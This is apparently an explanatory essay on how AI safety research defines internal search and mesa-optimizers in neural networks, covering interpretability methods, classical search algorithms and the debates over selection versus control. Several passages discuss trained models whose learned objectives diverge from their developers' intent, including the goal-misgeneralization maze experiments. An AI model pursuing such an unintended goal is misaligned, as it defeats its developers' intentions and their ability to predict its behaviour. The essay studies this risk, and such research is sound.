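# Generate-and-evaluate definitions of internal search in neural networks

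## The definition, and what happens inside a neural network

In AI safety research, internal search is a process inside a trained neural network that produces several options, scores each against some standard and selects by score. A chess program that tries out moves and keeps the best one does this in code that a programmer wrote. Nobody writes the procedure a neural network follows; training adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until its answers are good. The resulting procedure could be a search or a large collection of rules of thumb that never compare options.

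Safety researchers care about the difference because a search has an objective, the standard by which it scores candidates, and this objective may differ from the one the developers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave a definition that later writers commonly start from, and coined the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). Applying the definition requires knowing roughly what a network computes and how researchers find this out.

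### One small network

Imagine a mouse in a corridor of numbered squares, with a piece of cheese on one of them. A network takes two numbers, the mouse's square $m$ and the cheese's square $c$, and outputs a move. Its first layer computes three numbers:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, c - m), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, m - c), \qquad h_3 = \max(0,\, m + c)$$

Its second layer gives each move a score: $h_1$ for "right", $h_2$ for "left", and a constant 0.5 for "stay". It multiplies $h_3$ by zero in every score.

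The multipliers and the constant are the network's *weights*. These weights are invented for the example; a real network learns its weights in training, and they then stay the same for every input. The values $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are *activations*, which the network recomputes for each input. One run from input to output through the fixed sequence of layers is a *forward pass*. The three final scores are *logits*, and *argmax* picks the output with the highest logit. With the mouse on square 2 and the cheese on square 5, the activations are 3, 0 and 7, the logits are 3 for right, 0 for left and 0.5 for stay, and the mouse goes right. With the mouse on square 4 and the cheese on square 2, the activations are 0, 2 and 6, and the mouse goes left.

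Real networks have far more layers and far more numbers in each, but they too mostly multiply numbers, add them, and cut them off at a threshold. None of these operations is labeled "option" or "goal".

Most language models are *transformers*, which process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. As *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out, one layer updates the vector $z$ at a position in two steps:

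$$z' = z + \sum_{\text{heads}} H(z;\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(z')$$

The MLP is a small network like the one in the corridor, and it works on one position at a time. The attention heads $H$ move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how each head reads the streams at the current and earlier positions, computes a weight for each position, and writes a weighted mixture of information from them into the current stream. Because layers add to the stream, a result from an early layer can stay there until a later layer needs it, so *Tracr* (2023) treats the stream as a kind of memory. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the stream into logits, one for each possible next token. If a transformer searches within one forward pass, its options and their scores have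 to be somewhere in these vectors.

### Reading activations and replacing them

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a given piece of information from another model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers run the original model on many inputs, save the activations at some layer, train the probe to predict a property of the input from them (such as whether a word is a noun), and measure how often it is right.

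A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the corridor network, a probe could recover $m + c$ perfectly because $h_3$ is that sum, yet no move depends on $h_3$. The same thing happens in trained networks. Belinkov reports an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes could learn to predict a property even though it had the same value in every training example and so could not have helped the model with its task. Such information may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" from earlier processing.

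A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang, whose test Belinkov also reviews, randomized the labels so that a probe could succeed only by memorizing them. Non-linear probes tended to do nearly as well on these meaningless labels as on the real ones, so their high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. The gap was larger for linear probes. There is also some evidence in favour of probing, though it is only correlational. Lovering and colleagues found that the easier a property was to extract, the more a model's predictions agreed with it.

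*Activation patching* directly tests whether a network uses the information in some of its activations, by replacing them with activations from another input and observing the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs the second prompt while overwriting one set of activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows where information about the landmark affects the output. The result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Both of these are English sentences about the location of a building, so components that only track the language or the grammar don't contribute to the change.

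In the corridor, copying $h_1 = 3$ from the run where the mouse went right into the run where it went left changes the logits to 3 for right and 2 for left, so the mouse goes right instead. Copying $h_3$ instead, which replaces 6 with 7, has no effect.

Patching can also mislead. Suppose a component fires only when two others, A and B, are both in the right state. Copying A alone from a working run into a broken one repairs nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying a bad A into a working run would break it. The first direction tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. Some networks also have backup components that compensate when a main one fails; in one study they cite, the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. *From Approximation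 to Emergence* (2026) adds that a copied value may be incompatible with its new surroundings, and recommends combining patching with other interventions and with fresh examples.

Using a probe to read several possible moves from a network's activations provides initial evidence of search. One would also want to see that changing a move's internal score changes which move the network makes.

### The 2019 definition and its clauses

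Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score well on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system".

The search space consists of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar", so the list is open-ended. "Internally" means that the system itself runs the search. If an engineer compares forty designs and builds the best one, the engineer has done the search, not the product. The score ranks some elements above others. The objective used to assign the score must be explicitly represented in the system, so an objective that exists only in an observer's account of what the system achieves does not count.

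The wording varied. The glossary of the same paper has "internally-represented" where the main text has "explicitly represented". In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger spoke of a system "internally doing some sort of search according to some objective", with no separate clause about representation. None of these versions explicitly requires the system to *generate* anything. The generate-and-evaluate definition is a more procedural reading of the same idea, in which a network produces candidates, scores them against an objective and selects by score. It replaces the search space with candidates the network has to produce, and "looking for" with selection that depends on the scores.

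In the paper's examples, learning algorithms are optimizers because they search through possible settings of a network's weights and improve them against an objective. Planning algorithms do the same with plans, so they are optimizers too. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm and the person who designed it did the searching. The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, and Filan gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it.

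Image classifiers are like the bottle cap in this respect. Training optimizes them for low error, but Hubinger and colleagues hold that they do not "in general" perform optimization themselves. The researchers also say that a model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, and that search is pointless in tic-tac-toe because simple rules give perfect play. On AXRP, Hubinger discussed OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It looks as if it is trying to win, but he guessed, without having looked inside it, that it is mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" with little search.

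The most concrete positive case is TreeQN, a network for Atari games and a box-pushing task. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, built a tree search into its layers. The first layers turn the screen into a vector $z$. For each available action $a$, a transition function then computes a predicted next vector $z_a$, and a reward function predicts the immediate reward $r(z, a)$. The network applies the same functions to each predicted vector, and so on down to a fixed depth. With three actions and a depth of two, this makes three predicted states and then nine more. A value function estimates how good each predicted state is, and the network works its way back up the tree. In the simplest version, the value of an action is

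$$Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z_a, a')$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and, at the bottom of the tree, the value estimate takes the place of the maximum. (The version that Farquhar and colleagues trained replaces the maximum with a weighted average, so that training can adjust every branch and not only the best one.)

TreeQN fits every part of the definition. Its search space consists of sequences of actions, which it works through in its forward pass and scores using predicted rewards and values. Hubinger and colleagues call TreeQN an optimizer "by design" because people built the search into it, and they suggest that an ordinary network with enough capacity might learn a similar algorithm without anyone building it in.

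However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that nothing firmly ties TreeQN's predicted states to the real game. It can therefore also be seen as a *model-free* method, meaning one that estimates values without a model of what each action leads to, in which a recursive network with shared weights replaces the standard layers. Training the predicted states to match the real later ones did not improve performance, and they left reliably readable plans as an open problem. TreeQN counts as a searcher largely because its designers published its architecture, which shows the tree. If a network had no such published design, someone would have to find the tree in its activations.

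### Why a definition by internal structure

An easier definition, based on what a system achieves, would count everything as an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues use *behavioral objective* for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize, and observe that arguably even a brick has one. The bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap in every situation, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict what it will do next.

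Their stronger reason concerns new situations. On AXRP, Hubinger described a model that learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the end of each. Developers then put it in larger mazes with the arrow at a random place in the middle. The model may be unable to navigate the larger mazes. If it can, it may go to the end, as the developers wanted, or just as competently to the arrow. A model that would go to the end and one that would go to the arrow behave identically throughout training, so observing them there can't distinguish them. Hubinger made the same point about a model with an internal objective and a model with a bundle of heuristics, which can behave identically on every training example and then differently in new situations.

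Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment of this kind, adapting an idea of Hubinger's. They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent went to the corner instead. They trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

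These results confirm that behaviour in training does not determine which goal a network has learned, but they do not show that search was involved. Langosco and colleagues define the failure by behaviour alone (the agent gets low reward, but a goal explains its path better than a fixed routine does), and a good enough set of heuristics could produce that behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), which examines the internals of one of these maze networks, describes it as pursuing several goals, the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. This does not fit easily with the idea that a single objective function does the scoring.

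A structural definition also lets researchers argue about what training will produce. Filan objected in the interview that training selects on behaviour, and that researchers can say little about internals anyway. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem, but argued that when two models behave alike in training, the training process's *inductive biases* determine which one it produces. These are its built-in tendencies to find some solutions, such as simple ones, over others. Researchers need to know what an optimizer looks like inside to ask whether those biases favour optimizers.

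Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of such an argument. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each time a process cuts the space of possibilities in half. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It can build a model that does $x$ bits of searching for itself whenever it runs, at a cost of $f(x)$, and it has to spread whatever is left over $N$ different kinds of situation. Each situation then receives

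$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. Say that each bit of run-time search costs training ten bits. With five kinds of situation, an extra bit of search adds one and takes away two, so the best choice is no search at all. With twenty, it adds one and takes away only a half, and the best choice is as much search as the budget allows. Varied environments therefore favour search. So does a bias towards short programs, since a search procedure can be brief to state, whereas a penalty on running time counts against it. The authors admit that the model rests on questionable simplifications. Still, nobody could set it up for "systems that look as if they have goals", because such systems have no particular internal cost.

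### What the definition leaves open

All this assumes that search is the right thing to look for. Hubinger and colleagues ultimately fear a system that consistently pursues an unsafe goal, and they use search as a proxy for that. In a footnote, they assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but say it is unclear "both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". A network might consistently pursue a bad goal through heuristics alone, or it might search by different standards in different places and have no consistent goal overall. They also concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes it hard to check whether a given model is one. When Filan asked on AXRP how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger answered "I have no idea", and guessed that most networks at the time were not.

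Part of the difficulty is that the definition does not specify what counts as a candidate. The corridor network outputs three logits, one each for left, right and stay. If these count as candidates with scores, then argmax completes a search, both here and in every image classifier, yet the authors hold that image classifiers do not search. If they do not count, the definition needs a further condition that excludes them.

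The definition also leaves unclear what an objective is. Filan asked Hubinger about a maze program with misleading names. Its variable `my_utility` holds the length of the path, and its function `my_maximizer` minimizes that length, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger replied that the program's real objective is the negative of the labeled one, and that anyone who could see the names but not how the program works would misidentify it. A neural network has no such names, and "explicitly represented" could mean anything from a separate component that computes the score to a preference spread across all the weights.

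Hubinger and colleagues measure search in bits but don't say how many bits make a system an optimizer. Picking one of three moves in the corridor takes about 1.6 bits, and picking one of the nine action sequences in a small TreeQN takes about 3.2. Filan remarked that he spends much of his life acting on instinct or carrying out plans he made earlier, and asked whether he was a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought so, though not a central example, because people sometimes compare strategies and revise their habits accordingly. By that answer, a system can qualify even if most of what it does involves no search.

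## Generate-and-test and heuristic search in classical AI

In the AI programs of the 1950s and 1960s, the candidates and the method of scoring them were easy to identify because a programmer had specified both. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw built one of the first, the Logic Theorist, around 1955 to prove theorems in symbolic logic. It worked backwards from a theorem, producing statements from which the theorem would follow, until one of them matched an axiom or a theorem it had already proved. A few years later, Marvin Minsky surveyed attempts to make computers solve hard problems and divided the work into five areas, listing search first.

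Newell and Simon later turned this method into a general account of problem solving. They described a problem as a *test* for recognizing solutions and a *generator* for producing possible ones. Solving the problem means generating something that passes the test. AI researchers call this procedure *generate-and-test*.

*The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* (Bennett and Dietterich) uses a combination safe as its standard example of generate-and-test. The person at the dial is the generator and the safe is the test. A combination of three numbers from 0 to 99 has a million possibilities, and the person can only try them one after another because the safe doesn't indicate how close a wrong combination was. In chess, any beginner can recognize checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so chess programs generate legal moves and judge them by approximate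 scores.

Most problems of this kind have more structure than finding a safe's combination. A *state space* is the set of all possible situations, such as every arrangement of a sliding-tile puzzle. An *operator* changes one state into another, such as by sliding a tile into the gap. A program *expands* a state by applying the operators to it, which generates its neighbours. The *frontier* is the set of states generated but not yet expanded. With 30 operators available in every state, there are 810,000 possible four-step sequences. Programs cope with this growth by using a *heuristic*, a fallible rule of thumb or estimate that indicates which states look promising.

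Newell classed generate-and-test as a *weak method*, one that needs little knowledge of the task. Weak methods apply to almost any task but are slow. In 1969 he wrote of "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power".

### DENDRAL: scoring molecules

DENDRAL, a program from Stanford University, worked out the structure of unknown molecules. Its input was a chemical formula and a mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments that a molecule breaks into under an electron beam and how common each fragment is. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Heuristic DENDRAL*, describe a separate subprogram for each stage:

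1. One subprogram looks for telltale peaks in the spectrum and makes two lists, of substructures that every candidate must contain and of substructures that no candidate may contain. (Another picks out the peaks worth attending to.)
2. The structure generator produces the molecules that have the right atoms and respect these lists.
3. The predictor works out roughly what spectrum each of these molecules would give.
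4. The evaluation function compares the predicted spectrum with the real one and returns a score, and the program ranks the molecules by score.

698 chemically stable structures have the same formula as 3-octanone. Using the two lists, the generator produced three of them, including the correct one.

Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), explicitly borrow Newell's term for their program, in which a structure generator produces candidates and a predictor tests them. They report results for amino acids such as leucine, whose formula allows about 10,000 structures, 3,275 of them chemically plausible. The program generated 288 of the plausible structures, rejected 277 after predicting their spectra, and ranked the true structure tied for second. The score measured how well a molecule explained the spectrum under an incomplete theory of how molecules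 break up, so the best-scoring candidate was not always the right answer.

### A* on four points

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced A*, an algorithm for finding the shortest path through a weighted graph, in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). At the time, people used various ad hoc search strategies and had no common theory for comparing them. The paper showed how to bring knowledge about a particular problem into a mathematical theory of search. According to Wikipedia's article on A*, the work began with route planning for Shakey, a mobile robot. Nilsson first proposed a method that used only the estimated distance to the goal, and Raphael suggested adding the distance from the start.

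A* thus gives each point $n$ on the frontier the score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest route to $n$ found so far and $h(n)$ is a heuristic estimate of the cost from $n$ to the goal. The program always expands the point with the lowest $f$.

Suppose the start S connects to A by an edge of length 1 and to B by an edge of length 4. A connects to B by an edge of length 2 and to the goal G by an edge of length 6, and B connects to G by an edge of length 3. The estimates $h$ are 5 for S, 4 for A, 3 for B and 0 for G.

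| Step | Point taken from the frontier | Frontier afterwards, with $g + h = f$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 1 + 4 = 5; B: 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 2 | A | B: 3 + 3 = 6; G: 7 + 0 = 7 |
| 3 | B | G: 6 + 0 = 6 |
| 4 | G | stop |

In step 2, the program expands A and finds a path to B that costs 1 + 2 = 3. This is less than the direct connection's cost of 4, so the program replaces the old figure. It also finds a complete route, S–A–G, at a cost of 7. It keeps searching because B has a score of 6, so a route through B might cost less. Expanding B gives the route S–A–B–G at a cost of 6, the lowest possible.

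This works reliably only if the estimates never exceed the true remaining distance. If the estimate for B were 5 instead of 3, B would score 3 + 5 = 8 after step 2, so the program would take G from the frontier at 7 and return the longer route.

### Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses half of the moves. A program that uses *minimax* generates its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to a certain depth, then scores the positions at that depth with an evaluation function. It then works backward, taking the highest score where it chooses the move and the lowest where the opponent does. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of 3 and 9, and another allows replies that lead to 5 and 6. The first move is worth 3, because a good opponent will choose the reply that leads to 3, and the second is worth 5, so the program plays the second.

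*Monte Carlo tree search* builds its search tree unevenly. In each round, the program follows a path down the existing tree, favouring moves that have done well so far but also trying some it has rarely explored. It adds a new position at the end of the path and estimates its value, either by quickly playing the game to the end or by calling an evaluation function. It then updates the average result of every move on the path. After many rounds, it plays the move it has tried most often or the one with the best average.

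Both methods generate positions, but the program ultimately selects only its next move. Newell and Simon pointed out that search in chess serves to evaluate moves, not to generate proposed solutions. Most of the positions in the tree are therefore used to score moves, so representations of future positions inside a system are not necessarily representations of the options it chooses between.

### Why the parts are easy to find

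A candidate in these programs is a data structure. In DENDRAL it is a list of atoms and bonds, and in A* it is a point with its cost and the route to it. The evaluation is a procedure that a programmer can call on any candidate, even one the program would never generate, and the program selects between candidates by comparing two numbers.

Bennett and Dietterich found that comparison matters when they tried to reduce every search to one generator and one test. The reduction is simple if any solution will do. But a test that receives a single candidate can't determine whether it is the best one without generating all the others itself, which would make the generator pointless. The usual remedy is to store the best candidate so far and compare each new one with it.

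Because the parts are separate, anyone can change one and observe the effect. Raising the estimate for B from 3 to 5 made A* return a different route. Researchers use activation patching to look for this kind of evidence in a network. A programmer can also change the goal without changing anything else. *Searching for Search* (2022), by NicholasKees and janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, calls such algorithms *retargetable*. It points out that in handwritten searches the goal has a definite form and place: in Monte Carlo tree search it is an evaluation function, and in A* it is a location from which the program estimates distances.

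### Moving knowledge from the test into the generator

A program can reject wrong candidates or avoid generating them. To solve $7x + 2 = 4x + 11$, a crude program would try 0, 1, 2 and 3, checking each in the equation. A better one would subtract $4x$ and 2 from both sides, then divide by 3, which gives $x = 3$ without trying any wrong values. Newell and Simon used a linear equation of this kind to show that knowledge used in the test can be built into the generator. They still called the second procedure a search, with a tree that has a single branch. A definition that requires several scored candidates would exclude this procedure.

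Newell and Simon also held that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom considered more than a hundred. Grandmasters could search less because they knew perhaps 50,000 familiar patterns that suggested good moves. Search can also substitute for knowledge, as it did in 1997 when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with the help of an enormous amount of search. Newell and Simon had thought brute-force search an unpromising route to good chess.

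Bennett and Dietterich call the transfer *test incorporation*. In some cases it can continue until the generator is guaranteed to produce only solutions, so no test is needed. But it makes the program less flexible. A program that tries whole numbers can solve a different equation once someone changes the test, but one that can only rearrange linear equations cannot solve a cubic.

They also investigated whether such transfers can produce every general-purpose search method from plain generate-and-test, and concluded that they cannot. Their counterexample is hill climbing, in which a program keeps moving to a better neighbouring state until there is none. This finds the best state only if the landscape has a single peak and no flat stretches. The landscape's shape depends on both the generator's steps and the test's scores, so neither part contains this information alone. A programmer has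 to reformulate the test with the generator's steps in mind before there is anything to transfer.

DENDRAL's general method broke down on amines, a family of nitrogen compounds with very many possible structures. The Stanford team later worked out in advance what the mass spectra of different kinds of amine should look like, and used the results in a planning stage that restricted the generator. For the largest amine they tried, the formula allows 14,715,813 structures. The planning rules reduced these to 1,284,792 using the mass spectrum, and to one when a second measurement supplied the number of methyl groups. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the specialized method was up to 30,000 times as fast as the most general one. They describe the change as turning "first principles" into "cookbook recipes".

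Some search remained even here. The planning stage checked each structure in a list of 31 possible core structures for amines against the spectrum and discarded those that failed, which is generate-and-test on a much smaller scale. The recipes existed only because people had already done the reasoning behind them.

A trained network may be in the same position, with training in the role of the Stanford team. On the four-point graph, the true costs to the goal are 6 from S, 5 from A and 3 from B. A program that had these figures would need no frontier. At each point it could add the cost of each step to the remaining cost from that neighbour, choose the lowest total, and so follow S–A–B–G. A network could instead store "from S go to A, from A go to B, from B go to G" and produce the same route as A* without comparing anything. Between these extremes, a network might have learned to produce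 three or four good options and score only those, so finding few candidates inside it would not settle whether it searches.

### The same pattern in biology

The template also describes processes outside computing. Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, derived a general schema from theories of natural selection and applied it to two other biological theories. In the schema, individuals in a shared environment with a critical factor differ in whether they have some property. This difference affects how they interact with the environment, so those with the property benefit and the others suffer. Longer-term effects, such as increased reproduction, may follow.

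In Darden and Cain's standard example, the individuals are moths, the property is dark colour and the critical factor is the soot on the trees, which hides dark moths from birds. In Macfarlane Burnet's theory of antibodies, the individuals are immune cells with different reactive sites on their surfaces. A foreign substance activates the cells whose sites fit it, and these cells multiply and release antibodies. Gerald Edelman proposed that a signal in the brain similarly strengthens the groups of neurons that respond to it best. When Darden and Cain applied the schema to his theory, they found that he had not specified which features of a group's connections make it respond well to a particular signal.

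They contrast selection with *instructive* theories, in which the environment shapes the right form directly, without a pre-existing set of variants. Linus Pauling suggested in 1940 that an invading substance acts as a mould for the antibody against it, but later discoveries about how cells make proteins refuted this. A third kind of process, in which the environment triggers a ready-made response, can look like either. For example, bacteria already have the genes for the enzymes that digest lactose, and encountering lactose only switches them on. Biologists at first called this adaptation because, from outside, the bacteria seemed to be discovering a new response.

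This is evidence that selection among variants is a real and recurring kind of process, though Darden and Cain chose theories that biologists already regarded as selective, so we would expect one schema to fit them all. The schema is looser than generate-and-test because it deliberately leaves out how the variants arise and does not require anything to compute a score. Natural selection fits the schema, but no part of a moth population represents the standard "be hard to see against soot", so natural selection does not clearly meet the 2019 requirement that the system itself explicitly represent the objective.

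### From written programs to learned search

Hubinger and colleagues kept the space of options, the scoring and the preference for high scores from classical search. They did not require candidates to be written in explicit symbols, as they were in the old programs, so a candidate in a network need not resemble a move or a molecule. NicholasKees and janus expect that the more a network compresses its learned candidates, the harder they will be to recognize, because compression removes the regularities that distinguish a representation from noise.

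The definition also no longer requires separate modules for generating and scoring, so a network could do both in the same layers. It still requires an explicitly represented objective, which preserves some of the earlier separation. NicholasKees and janus argue that a search flexible enough to pursue many goals would probably keep the goal separate from the rest of the machinery, since the goal would have to be an input. This is a prediction about what training favours, and they had not tested it.

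The last difference is running time. A* runs until it takes the goal from the frontier, and it calls the same scoring procedure at every step. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and within one forward pass no layer can send its result back to itself. If a search needed to evaluate candidates at five successive stages, training would have to build the evaluation function five times, in different layers. TreeQN avoids this problem by reusing the same functions at every depth. NicholasKees and janus conclude that a transformer cannot run many of the algorithms that depend on listing and scoring large numbers of states, so a search inside one forward pass would have to be short or work on a space the network has already narrowed.

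## How search differs from steering, direct solution and stored heuristics

Good outputs are weak evidence of search, because a system can also produce them by correcting its course as it goes, by working out the answer with a formula, or by applying rules it learned in training. Disputes over the 2019 definition are often about whether it should exclude these methods.

### Steering by feedback

Responding to the 2019 paper, Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimizer" for two different things. Many of them, following the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, had measured optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski distinguished two kinds of process by what this space consists of. In a *selection process*, it consists of options that the system can construct and test. In a *control process*, the system takes only one path,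 and the other possibilities are things it could have done but didn't.

His main example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs an option (such as one setting of a network's weights), gets a score for it, tries another, and after many rounds outputs a single choice. It has four marks:

- It can construct any option in the space, though it may not have time to construct them all.
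- It gets direct feedback on the quality of each option.
- Trying one option does not change how good another one is.
- Only the final output matters, so a bad trial costs nothing but time.

A heat-seeking missile flies only once and gets full feedback only when the flight is over. Each turn affects the outcome and changes which turns remain possible. This also makes the missile's performance harder to measure. An observer can compare the output of simulated annealing with a randomly chosen option, but for the missile they have to decide what an unguided flight would have looked like, and may also have to infer the goal.

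A thermostat, the simplest of Demski's control processes with a sensor, measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off. Real thermostats explicitly represent their target temperature, so they meet the 2019 requirement of an explicit objective, but they fail the requirement of search. A thermostat never tests "on" before it turns on the heating, though one could redescribe it as searching over "on" and "off". The mouse's network in the corridor works in much the same way, one square at a time.

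A guided missile can have a simple model of where its target is. Demski guesses that it plans its course with explicit formulae. If he is right, a missile can have a model of the world and an objective represented in that model, but no goal in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because it doesn't search.

A chess program is a control process when it plays, because every move is final, but it chooses each move by search, which is a selection process. Demski calls using search inside a controller the best known way of building powerful controllers. The search succeeds if it finds a move that scores well in the program's model of the game, which is different from winning. A program with a mistake in its rules for castling could search flawlessly and still lose. Selection can also contain control. If evaluations are slow, choosing which option to test next is a control problem, because the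 time spent on a bad option cannot be recovered.

Demski tried to find the critical difference between selection and control and failed. Perfect feedback doesn't distinguish them, because gradient descent gets noisy feedback and still counts as selection, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Whether one choice affects the value of later ones doesn't distinguish them either. When a gambler chooses between slot machines whose odds never change, no pull affects the value of the next, but the gambler wins or loses real money each time, so Demski classes this as control. He also calls evolution "obviously a selection process", yet a commenter who checked it against the four marks found that only direct feedback clearly applied. Evolution can only modify existing organisms, earlier organisms are part of the environment of later ones, and there is no final output.

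By the end, Demski doubted that selection and control are different kinds of object. Someone can study a learning algorithm from outside, by asking how its one output performs in the world, or study a controller from inside, by looking for parts that correspond to beliefs, goals and plans. Selection and control would then be two kinds of analysis, and understanding a chess program would require both. He said he was "still somewhat confused".

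A member of the team behind the 2019 paper replied that it seemed right to treat selection and control as kinds of analysis, and explained why the paper had concentrated on selection. Given a very unusual input, a selector will still choose an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The team member had "fairly low confidence" in this, since a controller might behave coherently across a wide range of situations. Because systems do damage through their behaviour, the team would have liked a distinction based on behaviour alone, but had not found one. Demski added that a controller like the missile might be quite simple and use little computation, so a training method that penalized computation to prevent search might not prevent such a controller.

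### Computing the answer directly

Some problems have a procedure that leads straight to the answer. Take the equations

$$x + 2y = 8, \qquad 3x - y = 3$$

To solve $x + 2y = 8$ and $3x - y = 3$, Gauss–Jordan elimination subtracts three times the first equation from the second, which leaves $-7y = -21$, so $y = 3$. Subtracting $2y = 6$ from the first equation then gives $x = 2$. The procedure never generates a candidate pair of numbers and tests whether it works.

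The online essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best one, and calls a process more search-like the more candidates it considers. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose views the essay criticizes, replied that he uses the word differently. He means a general process that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. Listing actions and evaluating their consequences is one way to do this, but a "wildly inefficient" one. Gradient descent follows slopes, so it does hardly any evaluation of particular options. People working on hard problems, he said, spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

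The essay's author largely agreed with these descriptions but classified the cases differently. A* and gradient descent are central examples of search because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. People may evaluate only a few dozen, so their reasoning is "not very search-like". Gauss–Jordan elimination evaluates none, so it would be strange to call it a search algorithm, but Wentworth's definition seemed to include it. Another commenter objected that the definition also seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that only work on a small number of problems.

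That excludes the lookup table but doesn't settle whether elimination counts as search, since elimination can solve infinitely many systems of equations but no other kind of problem. Wentworth did not say how broad the class has to be. He claimed that AI researchers have historically used "search" in his sense. Newell and Simon's usage partly supports him, since they called solving a linear equation a search with a single branch, but A* and DENDRAL fit the narrower sense just as well.

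Each side chose a definition that suited its question. Wentworth was interested in whether a network might suddenly learn a general ability to solve problems, and the number of candidates it evaluates doesn't measure that. The essay was about what a network can compute with limited resources, where the number of candidates matters a great deal. Its author eventually adopted Demski's word "selection" to avoid confusion.

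One-step solutions are also a problem for definitions based on gradual improvement. To minimize $f(x) = x^2 - 6x + 11$, one can set its slope, $2x - 6$, to zero and get $x = 3$. This is the lowest point because the curve is convex (bowl-shaped). A commenter under *Selection vs Control* used a program of this kind as an objection to Alex Flint's account of optimization, in which a system moves from a large set of possible states into a smaller target set. The program optimizes, but it has no initial guess to improve. Another commenter replied that the computer running the program has an initial state, so the run is still a path through the computer's possible states. The objector answered that Flint's account requires the target set to lie within the set of starting states, and here the two might not overlap.

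Gradient descent finds the same minimum in steps. If it starts at $x = 7$ and each time moves downhill by a quarter of the slope, it visits 5, 4, 3.5 and so on. If something moves it from 4 to 9, it continues to 6 and then 4.5, and still ends up near 3. With the formula, someone who mistakenly writes the slope as $2x - 8$ will get 4, and no later step will correct the error. Two methods with identical outputs can therefore respond differently when an experimenter disturbs them halfway through.

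The generate-and-evaluate definition excludes the formula for minimizing a convex quadratic because the formula produces only one candidate. But a network that had learned this formula would respond to a new convex quadratic as readily as a search would, by taking in its coefficients and returning the best $x$.

### Storing answers during training

A system can also do its comparing in advance. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* distinguishes *direct optimization*, which works out the best response to each new situation as it arises, from *amortized optimization*, which learns a mapping from situations to good responses and then applies it. Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over many uses, and each answer afterwards takes little. "Direct" here means at run time, so the term covers Monte Carlo tree search and seems to cover elimination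 too.

A reader of the post suggested a clearer way to write the contrast, which in slightly adapted notation looks like this:

$$\text{direct:}\quad g(x) = \arg\min_{y \in A} L(x, y)$$

$$\text{amortized:}\quad g(x) = f_{\hat\varphi}(x), \quad \text{where } \hat\varphi = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\ell(y, f_\varphi(x))\big]$$

In the first line, $x$ is the situation, $A$ is the set of possible answers, and $L$ measures how bad an answer is. The system searches for the least bad answer every time it gets a new $x$. In the second line, training searches once for the weights $\varphi$ that bring the network's answers as close as possible, on average, to the good answers in a dataset $D$, with $\ell$ measuring the discrepancy. At run time, the network $f$ computes its output without minimizing anything.

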